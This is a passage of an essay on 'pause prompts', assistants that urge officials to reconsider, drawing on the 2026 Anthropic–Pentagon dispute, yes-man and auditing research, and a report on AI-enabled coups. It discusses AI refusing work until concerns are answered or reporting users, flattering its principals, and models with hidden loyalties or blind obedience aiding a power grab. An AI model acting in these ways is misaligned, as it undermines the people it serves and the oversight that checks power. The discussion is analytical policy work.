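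Michael more specifically accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage restrictions. Anthropic had apparently meant the call as a way to relax a ban when it mattered, but the Pentagon saw it as having to ask a company's permission during a crisis.

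This objection mostly doesn't apply to pause prompts, because the assistant has no ban to waive and the principal can ignore its advice. A military lawyer or an intelligence analyst can tell a general to wait without joining the chain of command. But the objection would apply if the assistant refused to help until the general had answered its concerns, or if it reported the general to the company.

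### A question about a raid

The closest thing to a pause prompt in the dispute was a question that an Anthropic executive reportedly asked. In January 2026, US forces used Claude, through the military software supplier Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that the executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with anyone, apart from routine technical matters.

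Michael's memo, apparently referring to the same incident, gave as one reason for the designation that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology". Lin noted in the order that the government's records don't show what the question was about. The government counted the question against Anthropic even though Michael named no step that the company took to stop the operation, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

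This should worry anyone who hopes that powerful people will tolerate advice because it is only advice. But a pause prompt would come from the software before an operation and go only to the official using it, whereas this question came from a company executive after the raid and went to another contractor. A general might forgive a private question from an assistant more easily than signs that a supplier is discussing a secret operation with others.

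Lin's explanation of the punishment supports this. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it publicly, since the private negotiations had stayed respectful and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. If Lin is right, an assistant's private advice to its user is much less provocative than Anthropic's public criticism. The government's own explanation was that Anthropic had refused to accept its terms. That doesn't obviously count against pause prompts either, because an assistant that urges a pause still does the work.

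But the government's lawyers also raised a fear that does bear on pause prompts, arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. An undisclosed tendency to urge officials to reconsider certain operations would seem to confirm this fear. A supplier could address it by disclosing the tendency, which the Pentagon would probably find anyway. Before approving each new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested how it responded to prompts that imitated real work. They could then have asked Anthropic to remove the behaviour long before any commander saw a pause prompt.

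### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which let different courts reach opposite conclusions. Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, before Lin in San Francisco, and challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

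Lin suspended the bans and the first designation on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. The designation also failed under the statute itself. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo, and the government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after installation. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought it odd to call a company a saboteur while working with it on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos in April.

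Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The March injunction protected Anthropic only from the additional penalties and did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the court refused to suspend the second designation on 8 April. The United States was at war with Iran by then. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital AI.

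At the hearing in May, two of the three judges emphasized how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the government had overreached.

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a national security risk. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military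 operations to fail.

Katsas's concern applies more to a refusal than to a contractual ban, and it barely applies to a pause prompt. But the ruling lets the Pentagon treat a supplier's limits as a security risk even when the supplier has no hostile intent. That could make suppliers nervous about any behaviour that a defence secretary might call a constraint.

The majority's reading of the statute has drawn considerable criticism. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words showed that Congress had other threats in mind. The technology trade association CCIA says in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

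On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

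### What the punishment did to other companies

Contractors began to leave well before either court made a final decision. Lockheed Martin said within a week that it would look to other suppliers, and expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier. Another company, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

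Few if any of these firms had a complaint about Claude. They left, or thought about leaving, because a much larger customer had told them to. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products. A powerful customer that leaves can cause others to leave too, including some who would happily have stayed, which is different from the displacement that critics of pause prompts usually have in mind.

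A supplier deciding whether to keep pause prompts in a government product would therefore have to consider more than the value of that contract. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic estimated its possible losses at no less than ten times as much. Even a 10% chance of losing $2 billion would mean an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the whole agreement. Anthropic also gained many consumers who admired its stand, but a company couldn't count on the same support for a pause prompt that nobody outside the Pentagon saw.

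### How long it took to leave

In February, when Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, one official told Axios that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. Another conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

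Civilian agencies moved much faster, as Lin's order shows. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Lin's March injunction then suspended the ban, so these agencies could have gone back to using Claude.

| Who left | When | Days after the ban of 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February | 0 |
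| Department of Veterans Affairs | 3 March | 4 |
| Treasury | About 6 March | 7 |
| Pentagon, about 90% of classified work | By 10 September | 195 |
| Pentagon, all use | By 20 October | At most 235 |

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes Michael, who gave reporters the 90% estimate on 10 September. He said all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, had moved "months ago", and he expected the switch to be finished by the end of September. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 20 October, more than a month after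 its deadline, and had not explained the delay.

Michael was responsible for the move and had reason to make it sound smooth. The "about 90%" figure was a spoken estimate, and Michael didn't say whether it counted programs, users or requests. The remaining tenth could have included some of the most difficult systems.

Even so, the Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded assistant on secret networks in less than eight months, during a war. Critics who thought this integration would keep it there were right only for a while. Six months is a long time in a military campaign, and a commander who disliked Claude in March could not have had it replaced that week. But a principal planning several years ahead can easily wait that long.

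New suppliers also took time to arrive. OpenAI had agreed by February to let GenAI.mil use its models, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform only on 31 August. It took this long even though OpenAI was willing and the work was unclassified. Much of the delay in leaving Claude may therefore have come from how slowly the Pentagon installs any software.

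### Were the replacements any good?

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". This may well be true, but Michael was defending the decision, and it isn't clear how old the Claude models in the comparison were. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude after March, so the users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude from the previous winter.

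One official, who spoke to Vincent anonymously, was less impressed with the government's tools. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, which didn't let the official build agents or connect the assistant to an inbox. ChatGPT would presumably have been slower on GenAI.mil too. Another official was so keen on AI that they refused to look at any work staff hadn't put through it at least once.

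Nobody in these accounts compared the quality of the assistants' advice. Speed matters a great deal to a soldier sorting images, but a fast answer about whether to start an operation can be a bad one. A useful comparison would show whether Grok and ChatGPT raised the same doubts as Claude about the same plans. The Pentagon may have run such tests in private. If it hasn't, it may not know what useful advice it lost by replacing Claude.

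The most lasting change may be that the Pentagon no longer relies on a single model. Michael called the earlier dependence on Claude a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind. Using several models is sensible purchasing and protects the military if one company's model fails, but it also makes pause prompts easier to avoid. Once several models are available on the classified networks, an official who dislikes one model's answer to a secret question can easily ask another, which was impossible when Claude was the only one there.

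### When the supplier leaves

In two earlier cases the supplier withdrew. In one, thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Palantir became the main contractor, and Maven grew into the system on which the military later used Claude. Google later returned to working with the Pentagon, and its Gemini model was on GenAI.mil before ChatGPT and Grok. Its withdrawal kept its staff off Maven for some years and perhaps delayed the project a little, but did not persuade the Pentagon that the project was a mistake.

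In August 2025, journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and found evidence for parts of the story. In September it cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

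Neither government punished its supplier the way the US government punished Anthropic. Google and Microsoft were much larger than Anthropic and sold these governments many other things, which may have made punishment less attractive. Neither company had publicly told a defence secretary that it would not give way. In all three cases the customer found, or at least looked for, another way to do the work.

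Microsoft could enforce its rule because the services ran on its own servers and it could switch them off. Anthropic, however, could neither monitor nor stop the model it had handed over, so its restrictions depended on the Pentagon keeping a promise. A pause prompt doesn't depend on a promise, because the model itself generates it. The prompt would have kept appearing on the classified network until the Pentagon gave the model different instructions or replaced it.

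## Are the most powerful principals the most likely to leave?

The Pentagon was able to replace Claude and wanted to, but power may make it easier to get a compliant assistant without making anyone want one more. A critic who says that the most powerful principals will be the first to escape pause prompts has to show that power increases both the ability to switch and the desire to. The claim about ability is mostly true. The claim about desire is harder to establish, because nearly all the evidence concerns human advisers, who have careers to protect and can sometimes take their ruler's place.

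### What power makes easier

A large customer can get product changes that a small one can't. Suppose a supplier would have to spend $2 million to make and maintain a version of its assistant without pause prompts. It would do this for a ministry that pays $50 million a year, but not for a thousand subscribers who each pay $240 a year, even if they all asked, because together they bring in only $240,000.

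States and large technology firms may also have their own data centres and engineers. Running a big open-weight model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and a custom model costs millions. Most people cannot afford either, but both are a small fraction of a defence budget.

Power helps much less with the easy ways of avoiding a pause prompt. Anyone can open a second assistant or type "don't comment on the decision". A head of government may find it harder than a student does to open a second assistant, because security staff will object to cabinet papers going into a website. Power mainly lets someone avoid the prompts while keeping both secrecy and a good model. It also lets one person decide for many, so powerful people's leaving would matter more even if they wanted to leave no more often than anyone else.

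### The heads of AI companies

The chief executive of a leading AI company can get a compliant assistant without giving up any quality, because staff can train a compliant version of the company's newest model before anyone outside has used it. Other principals have to choose from what is on the market, so if the best model comes with pause prompts, they lose quality by switching. In the earlier condition for leaving, the chief executive's *L*, the yearly loss from using a less suitable model, is therefore zero. A chief executive who wanted an outside assistant's candour might even have to accept an older model to get it.

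The leaders of AI companies also decide what the published rules say and which models they cover. Anthropic's constitution, for example, doesn't cover some specialised models. AI companies commonly keep versions of their models for testing that they haven't trained to refuse requests. Outsiders can test whether a public assistant questions their plans, but they can't see how an unreleased one answers the company's leaders.

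For now, a chief executive who wants a more compliant AI needs staff to make the change, and one of them might go to the board or talk to a journalist. But a company might make the same change innocently, by training its internal models to ask fewer questions because interruptions slow down engineers who work with an AI agent all day. The chief executive would then have a compliant adviser without having asked for one.

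This makes AI company leaders the people most clearly able to remove pause prompts. They also make some of the decisions for which the prompts would be most useful, such as whether to keep training a model that shows signs of deception. But they may not want to remove the prompts. Some of them have approved documents that include requests for models to voice concerns, though they could have left those requests out.

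### Rulers who fear their viziers

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a well-known paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines why powerful people surround themselves with poor advisers. It starts from a dictator's fear that a close associate will join a plot. A clever vizier (a ruler's chief minister) governs well but can also judge which plots are likely to succeed, and so knows when betrayal would be worthwhile. A mediocre vizier can't tell a strong plotter from a weak one, and finds it safer to stay loyal.

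A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a plotter approaches the vizier each year, and the plot fails if the vizier stays loyal. One plotter in five is strong and would succeed 90% of the time with the vizier's help. The rest are weak and would succeed 10% of the time with that help. The vizier gains 100 from helping a plot that succeeds, loses 100 from helping one that fails, and gets nothing for staying loyal.

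A mediocre vizier knows only the average chance of success:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Joining the plot would therefore bring the vizier 26 − 74 = −48 on average, so a mediocre vizier stays loyal. A competent vizier can recognise a strong plotter, and joining one brings 90 − 10 = 80. The competent vizier therefore betrays the ruler in one year out of five, and the ruler falls with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

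Suppose a year in power is worth 110 to the ruler with a competent vizier and 100 with a mediocre one, and losing power is worth nothing.

| Ruler's situation | Value of a competent vizier | Value of a mediocre vizier | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure: one plotter in five is strong | 82% × 110 = 90.2 | 100 | Mediocre |
| Secure: one plotter in twenty is strong | 95.5% × 110 = 105.1 | 100 | Competent |

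Insecure rulers give up good government to stay in power, while secure rulers can risk employing talented people. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to sacrifice competence. One of them later called their work a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it roughly shows how something works but isn't much use for precise forecasts.

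Very little of this applies to an AI assistant. An assistant can't become sultan, and a plotter can't offer it a province. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives a related explanation based on what subordinates could do if they stopped serving the dictator, but an assistant has no other post to go to either. The dictator in Egorov and Sonin's theory objects to a good adviser only because the adviser might use the same knowledge to betray him. Without that risk, the ruler in the example would choose the competent adviser every time.

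Two fears do carry over. The ruler may suspect the company that made the assistant, or a foreign government with influence over that company. The Pentagon's lawyers raised much the same worry about Anthropic. That suspicion gives the ruler a reason to want a model built at home, and whoever builds it can leave out the pause prompts. The ruler may also dislike being advised to consult other people, because an insecure dictator who shows colleagues a plan is revealing it to possible plotters. Prompts to wait or look at another option don't carry that danger.

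### Why subordinates agree with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how a boss who wants honest advice can end up with flattery. This happens when nobody can check the advice against the facts, so the boss has to judge it by personal opinion.

Suppose a boss wants to know how many months a product will take and privately guesses six. An analyst studies the question and concludes it will take twelve. The truth won't be known for a long time, so the boss offers a bonus of $10,000, minus $1,000 for each month the analyst's answer differs from the boss's guess. If the analyst doesn't know the guess, careful research is the best way to get close to it, because both are trying to estimate the same thing. But an analyst who has picked up the boss's guess can say "six" and get the full $10,000, while an honest answer earns $4,000. The boss then mistakes the analyst's agreement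 for evidence that the guess was right.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up this kind of incentive pay, and accept less effort, so that its workers stay honest. The pressure to conform also tends to centralise decisions, since there is less point in asking people who will repeat what the boss already believes. In reply, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a suitably designed contract can lead a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully.

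An AI assistant gets no bonus, but its training can create a similar incentive to please. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who can't check an answer for accuracy may instead reward whatever matches their own opinion. Advice on a major one-off decision is very hard to check, so this sort of training might produce the most flattery where candour would be most useful. Users also tend to reveal their opinion in the question itself, so the assistant doesn't have to guess it. The supplier also has a commercial incentive to please the customer, because it wants them to renew.

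But none of this shows that powerful people would leave a candid assistant. Prendergast's theory explains why a leader may receive flattery without seeking it. The boss in the theory doesn't want yes men and loses money by having them.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the theory goes wrong here. If bosses wanted independent estimates, they would hide their own opinions until the last moment and keep their subordinates from conferring. Bosses with yes men usually do the opposite and make their views clear. The post suggests that they value agreement because other people can see it. They may be showing dominance, or they may have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree. Even a chief executive has to impress investors and customers.

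That seems right about many meetings, and it gives leaders a motive other than vanity to avoid pause prompts. A chief executive who wants to tell the board that "we ran this past the AI and it found no problems" needs an assistant that finds none. But a leader alone with an assistant can concede a point without losing face.

### Companies that shop for a kinder auditor

Auditing offers large-scale evidence on whether clients leave advisers who give them bad news. Companies pay auditors to check their accounts, and an auditor who finds a serious problem, or doubts that the company will survive, has to say so in a published report. After an unfavourable report, the share price can fall, borrowing can become harder, and executives can lose money or their jobs. Managers therefore have a reason to replace an auditor who is likely to write one. Replacing an auditor for this reason is called opinion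 shopping.

By the mid-1990s, American researchers had concluded that companies couldn't get a better audit opinion by changing auditors, because the new auditor's opinion was generally no better than the old one's. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the new opinion should instead be compared with the one the company would have received if it had stayed. Suppose 100 struggling companies change auditors, and 30 had an unfavourable report before the change and 30 have one after it. If 45 would have had an unfavourable report by staying, because their finances were getting worse, then changing spared 15 companies, but a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit.

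To get round this, Lennox used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as on those that changed. From these he predicted how likely each company was to get an unfavourable report either way:

advantage of changing = P(unfavourable if it keeps its auditor) − P(unfavourable if it changes)

If companies shop for audit opinions, those with more to gain from changing auditors should change more often, and in Britain they did. If researchers had left out the companies that kept their auditors, they would have wrongly concluded that no shopping took place.

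Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the method to the United States, where companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one. The sample covered 19,273 company-years from 1996 to 1998, according to *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees when Audit Firms are Dismissed*, a review of the research. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. The dismissals motivated by opinion shopping came later in the reporting year than the others, perhaps because managers waited to see what the old auditor would conclude, needed time to find a compliant replacement, or wanted to give the new one less time to find problems.

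Only about one dismissal in six was an attempt to escape bad news. But the number of such dismissals is a poor measure of their effect, because the companies that made them were the ones whose investors most needed the warning. In an earlier working paper, *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, Lennox found that switching also made audit reports less accurate, because the new auditors knew less about the company. A user who takes a question to a new assistant has the same problem, because the new assistant knows less about them.

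Lennox also examined audit committees, the groups of directors who are supposed to oversee the auditor. The committees were more likely to disapprove of a dismissal that seemed motivated by opinion shopping. Independent members of the committees that disapproved were then more likely to leave, though Lennox couldn't tell whether managers had pushed them out or they had resigned in protest.

Later research mostly supports the claim that companies shop for audit opinions. The American Accounting Association describes a study of some 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years, which identified when keeping an auditor improved a company's chance of avoiding a warning about its survival and when switching did. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used Lennox's method on Spanish companies and found that changing audit firm worked, but changing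 partner within the same firm did not. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found that companies shopped more for opinions on their internal controls, the systems that keep accounts reliable, where auditors competed harder for clients. This is an uncomfortable result for regulators, who had hoped that more competition would break up cosy relationships between auditors and companies. Competition could also encourage shopping in the market for AI assistants, which has several eager suppliers.

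Executives seem to shop for advice about their own pay as well. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* examined companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms listed in London, from 2002 to 2008. When a company switched its main pay consultant, its chief executive got a larger salary rise that year and a less risky mix of pay. There was no such pattern when companies added consultants without dropping the main one. The link could also arise because boards that had already decided to pay more wanted a new consultant.

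Power didn't obviously help companies get kinder audit opinions. The accounting professor Francis (2000) wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the common presumption that auditors lose objectivity when they depend heavily on a client. He and Kenneth Reynolds found "the exact opposite" among the five biggest audit firms. Larger clients had less freedom in their accounting and were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive. A likely reason is that auditors face lawsuits and public disgrace when a large client collapses. AI suppliers currently have much less to fear if an important customer makes a terrible decision that an assistant failed to question.

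Managers shop for audit opinions because investors and lenders will read them. If only the managers could see the reports, they would have little reason to pay for more flattering ones. A pause prompt normally goes to one person, so the auditing evidence applies to it rather weakly. The evidence applies much better where a board, a court or a successor might later read the conversation, since the principal then has a reason to make sure that no warning is on file.

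### Obama's lawyers and the Libya campaign

In 2011 President Barack Obama had to choose between advisers on a question of war. That March, American forces had joined an air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya without authorisation from Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gave Obama 60 days, until 20 May, to obtain authorisation or end American involvement in "hostilities".

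Savage (2011), in *2 Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*, reported in The New York Times that two senior government lawyers thought the Libya campaign amounted to hostilities and had told the White House so. They were Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, and Caroline Krass, who was temporarily running the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If they were right, Obama had to stop or scale back the mission. The White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, thought the campaign fell short of hostilities. Obama agreed with Bauer and Koh, and the campaign continued.

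The Office of Legal Counsel normally settles such questions for the government. Presidents can ignore its advice but rarely do (Associated Press, 2011). Obama already had several legal advisers, much as a firm may already have several AI assistants. Two of the advisers supported what he wanted to do, so he could get a different answer without dismissing anyone or looking outside the government.

Obama may have believed that the narrow reading was correct. The statute doesn't define "hostilities", and Koh made a serious argument for that reading in his Senate testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He pointed to the limited mission, the low risk to American troops, the small chance of escalation and the modest means used, and said the position was "carefully limited to the facts of the present operation". Critics found the argument strained. *Libya and "Hostilities"* (Morrison, 2011) cites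 a report that American aircraft carried out scores of strikes after the United States handed command to NATO. Obama was also a lawyer, as Lawfare pointed out, and was better placed than most presidents to form his own opinion. Nobody outside the White House can say whether Koh's argument persuaded him on its merits or because it was useful.

Legal advice of this kind also has more force than a pause prompt. A finding that the campaign was illegal would have been very hard to defy in public, so it came close to a refusal. A president has less reason to leave an assistant that only suggests asking Congress. Obama also knew that his usual legal authority disagreed with him, and within weeks newspaper readers knew it too. A president who consulted only a compliant assistant might never have learned that there was a case against him, and no one could have leaked it.

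### Reasons to keep a candid assistant

Powerful people often suffer from their own mistakes. Suppose a chief executive owns 2% of a company and is considering a merger that could lose it $1 billion. The executive's share of that loss would be $20 million. If a pause prompt has even a 1% chance of preventing the loss, it is worth $200,000 to the executive, which should outweigh a good deal of irritation.

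This depends on the executive believing in the one-in-a-hundred chance. Someone who is certain that the merger is sound will put that chance at zero, and long success can make people certain. The calculation also changes if other people would bear the loss. So high stakes give a leader a reason to want candour only if the leader would bear some of the loss and admits to being fallible.

The vizier's disadvantages as an adviser are also an argument for AI. An insecure ruler has few people to talk to honestly, since any of them might repeat or exploit what they hear. An assistant on the ruler's own computers could be both competent and safe. It could tell a president that a plan is foolish without the defence minister learning that anyone thought so. The powerful might therefore value private candour from a machine more than ordinary people do, since ordinary people can get it from their friends.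 No one seems to have tested this on actual leaders.

Leaders also act through organisations, whose members use assistants too. When a minister needs a paper, an analyst usually drafts it and sees the pause prompt. A minister who wants no such prompts has to order their removal from everyone's assistant, and people may notice and resent that order. Ignoring the prompts doesn't stop the analyst from thinking about them.

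Prendergast's theory suggests that an analyst who knows what the minister wants to hear has good reason to leave the assistant's doubts out of the briefing paper. The assistant's suggestion to pause then reaches only the analyst, who has no power to act on it, and never the minister, who does. The suggestion helps more if several people see it, as when a legal team and a budget office each ask the assistant about the same plan, because a minister will find it harder to ignore a concern that both raise.

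### Obedient AI in place of staff

All of this assumes there are still analysts. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report, considers what happens when AI can do their work. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running. Those people can refuse, delay, leak or resign, so a leader who attempts something outrageous has to worry that enough of them will. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

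If AI systems can replace these people and simply obey whoever is in charge, the leader no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could let a small group seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to the head of state alone. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government and the army later adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan, persuade and hack. The heads of AI companies are well placed to do the second and third, for the same reasons that they can easily get a compliant adviser.

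Some simple arithmetic shows how much of a check staff can provide. Suppose that an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, each with a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

If 20 copies of one AI model do the same work, their reactions will be much more alike. If that model is disposed to obey, all 20 will probably pass the order on, leaving almost no chance of an objection. Real officials aren't independent either, since they watch each other and fear the same boss, so 64% is too high. People have also carried out many terrible orders. But a human organisation has at least some variety, which a leader can't remove by changing one setting.

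The similarity of the copies could also work against a would-be dictator, because if the model tended to object to unlawful orders, all 20 copies would probably object. That is more resistance than most governments could expect from their staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules that stop AI systems from assisting with coups, and to check the systems for secret loyalties.

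Someone who has already decided to seize power would click past any prompt to pause, so the assistant should refuse to help them. Pause prompts might have more effect on the people whose help the plotter still needs, such as a colonel who asks an assistant to schedule troop movements without knowing what they are for. If the assistant suggests checking the order with a military lawyer, the colonel could start to consider objecting. The plotter would therefore have a strong reason to remove that assistant beforehand, but other people could notice a change to the whole army's software.

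## Could pause prompts be made worth keeping?

A plotter will always want to get rid of an assistant that raises doubts, but most principals aren't plotters, and many would probably keep a pause prompt that had once saved them from an expensive mistake. A developer who makes the prompts seem worth the interruption can keep these customers without any law or agreement between suppliers.

The designs people like may not be the ones that work. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people reason about a problem before they can accept an AI's recommendation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did in their study, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

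Forcing doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause prompt is milder than forcing, so it should annoy people less, but it may also have less effect.

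### How often should prompts appear?

HabitLab is a browser extension that people install to spend less time on sites such as Facebook. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) varied how often the extension interrupted 1,108 users to ask how strict it should be. Users who were asked on a quarter of their visits abandoned HabitLab at 78% of the rate of those who were asked every time. Users who were never asked didn't stay significantly longer than those who were always asked, so an occasional interruption may have helped to keep people, perhaps by giving them a sense of control.

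In a related test, people typically answered the question in under two seconds, so the interruption itself, rather than the lost time, probably drove users away when questions were frequent. A chief executive might lose patience sooner than HabitLab's users, who had asked for help with their habits and were answering a question that didn't challenge their judgment.

Rare prompts also keep their effect for longer. In 2021 Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post a reply that an algorithm had classed as offensive. The user could edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway, and nobody saw more than two prompts a day. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) covers 219,052 users over six weeks, half of whom could get the prompt. People cancelled 11% of the replies that triggered their first prompt, but became less likely to cancel or revise as they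 saw more prompts.

That kind of limit means that some bad decisions get no prompt. Users in the comparison group, who saw no prompts, sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each during the experiment, but only about 2.1 of these met Twitter's conditions for a prompt, probably in large part because of the daily limit. About two-thirds would therefore have gone out without a prompt even if prompts had been turned on for these users. Likewise, an assistant limited to six pause prompts a year can't urge a user to pause before a seventh bad decision.

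### Which decisions deserve a prompt?

It is hard to reserve pause prompts for important decisions, because so few requests to an assistant involve one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a director sends an assistant 5,000 requests a year, ten of which concern important decisions. The assistant recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. The director then gets nine well-placed prompts and about 50 misplaced ones, and will soon stop reading any of them. If the assistant wrongly flags only 0.1%, the director gets about five misplaced prompts, so most of the prompts concern important decisions.

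Twitter came close to this standard. Before the experiment, people checked a sample of the replies its algorithm had flagged and agreed that 95% were toxic. But an offensive reply can usually be recognized by its wording, while a request to "make this paragraph shorter" could be about a picnic or a merger. Someone will often need to tell an assistant beforehand which matters are important.

A useful pause prompt also has to account for what the principal has already done. An executive who showed the safety team's findings to the board yesterday doesn't need a suggestion to do so today. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes an experiment with deliberately awkward chatbots, including one that replied only with questions. That chatbot helped some people who were still forming an opinion but frustrated a participant who had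 already settled on an argument and wanted material to support it.

### How much effort can a prompt ask for?

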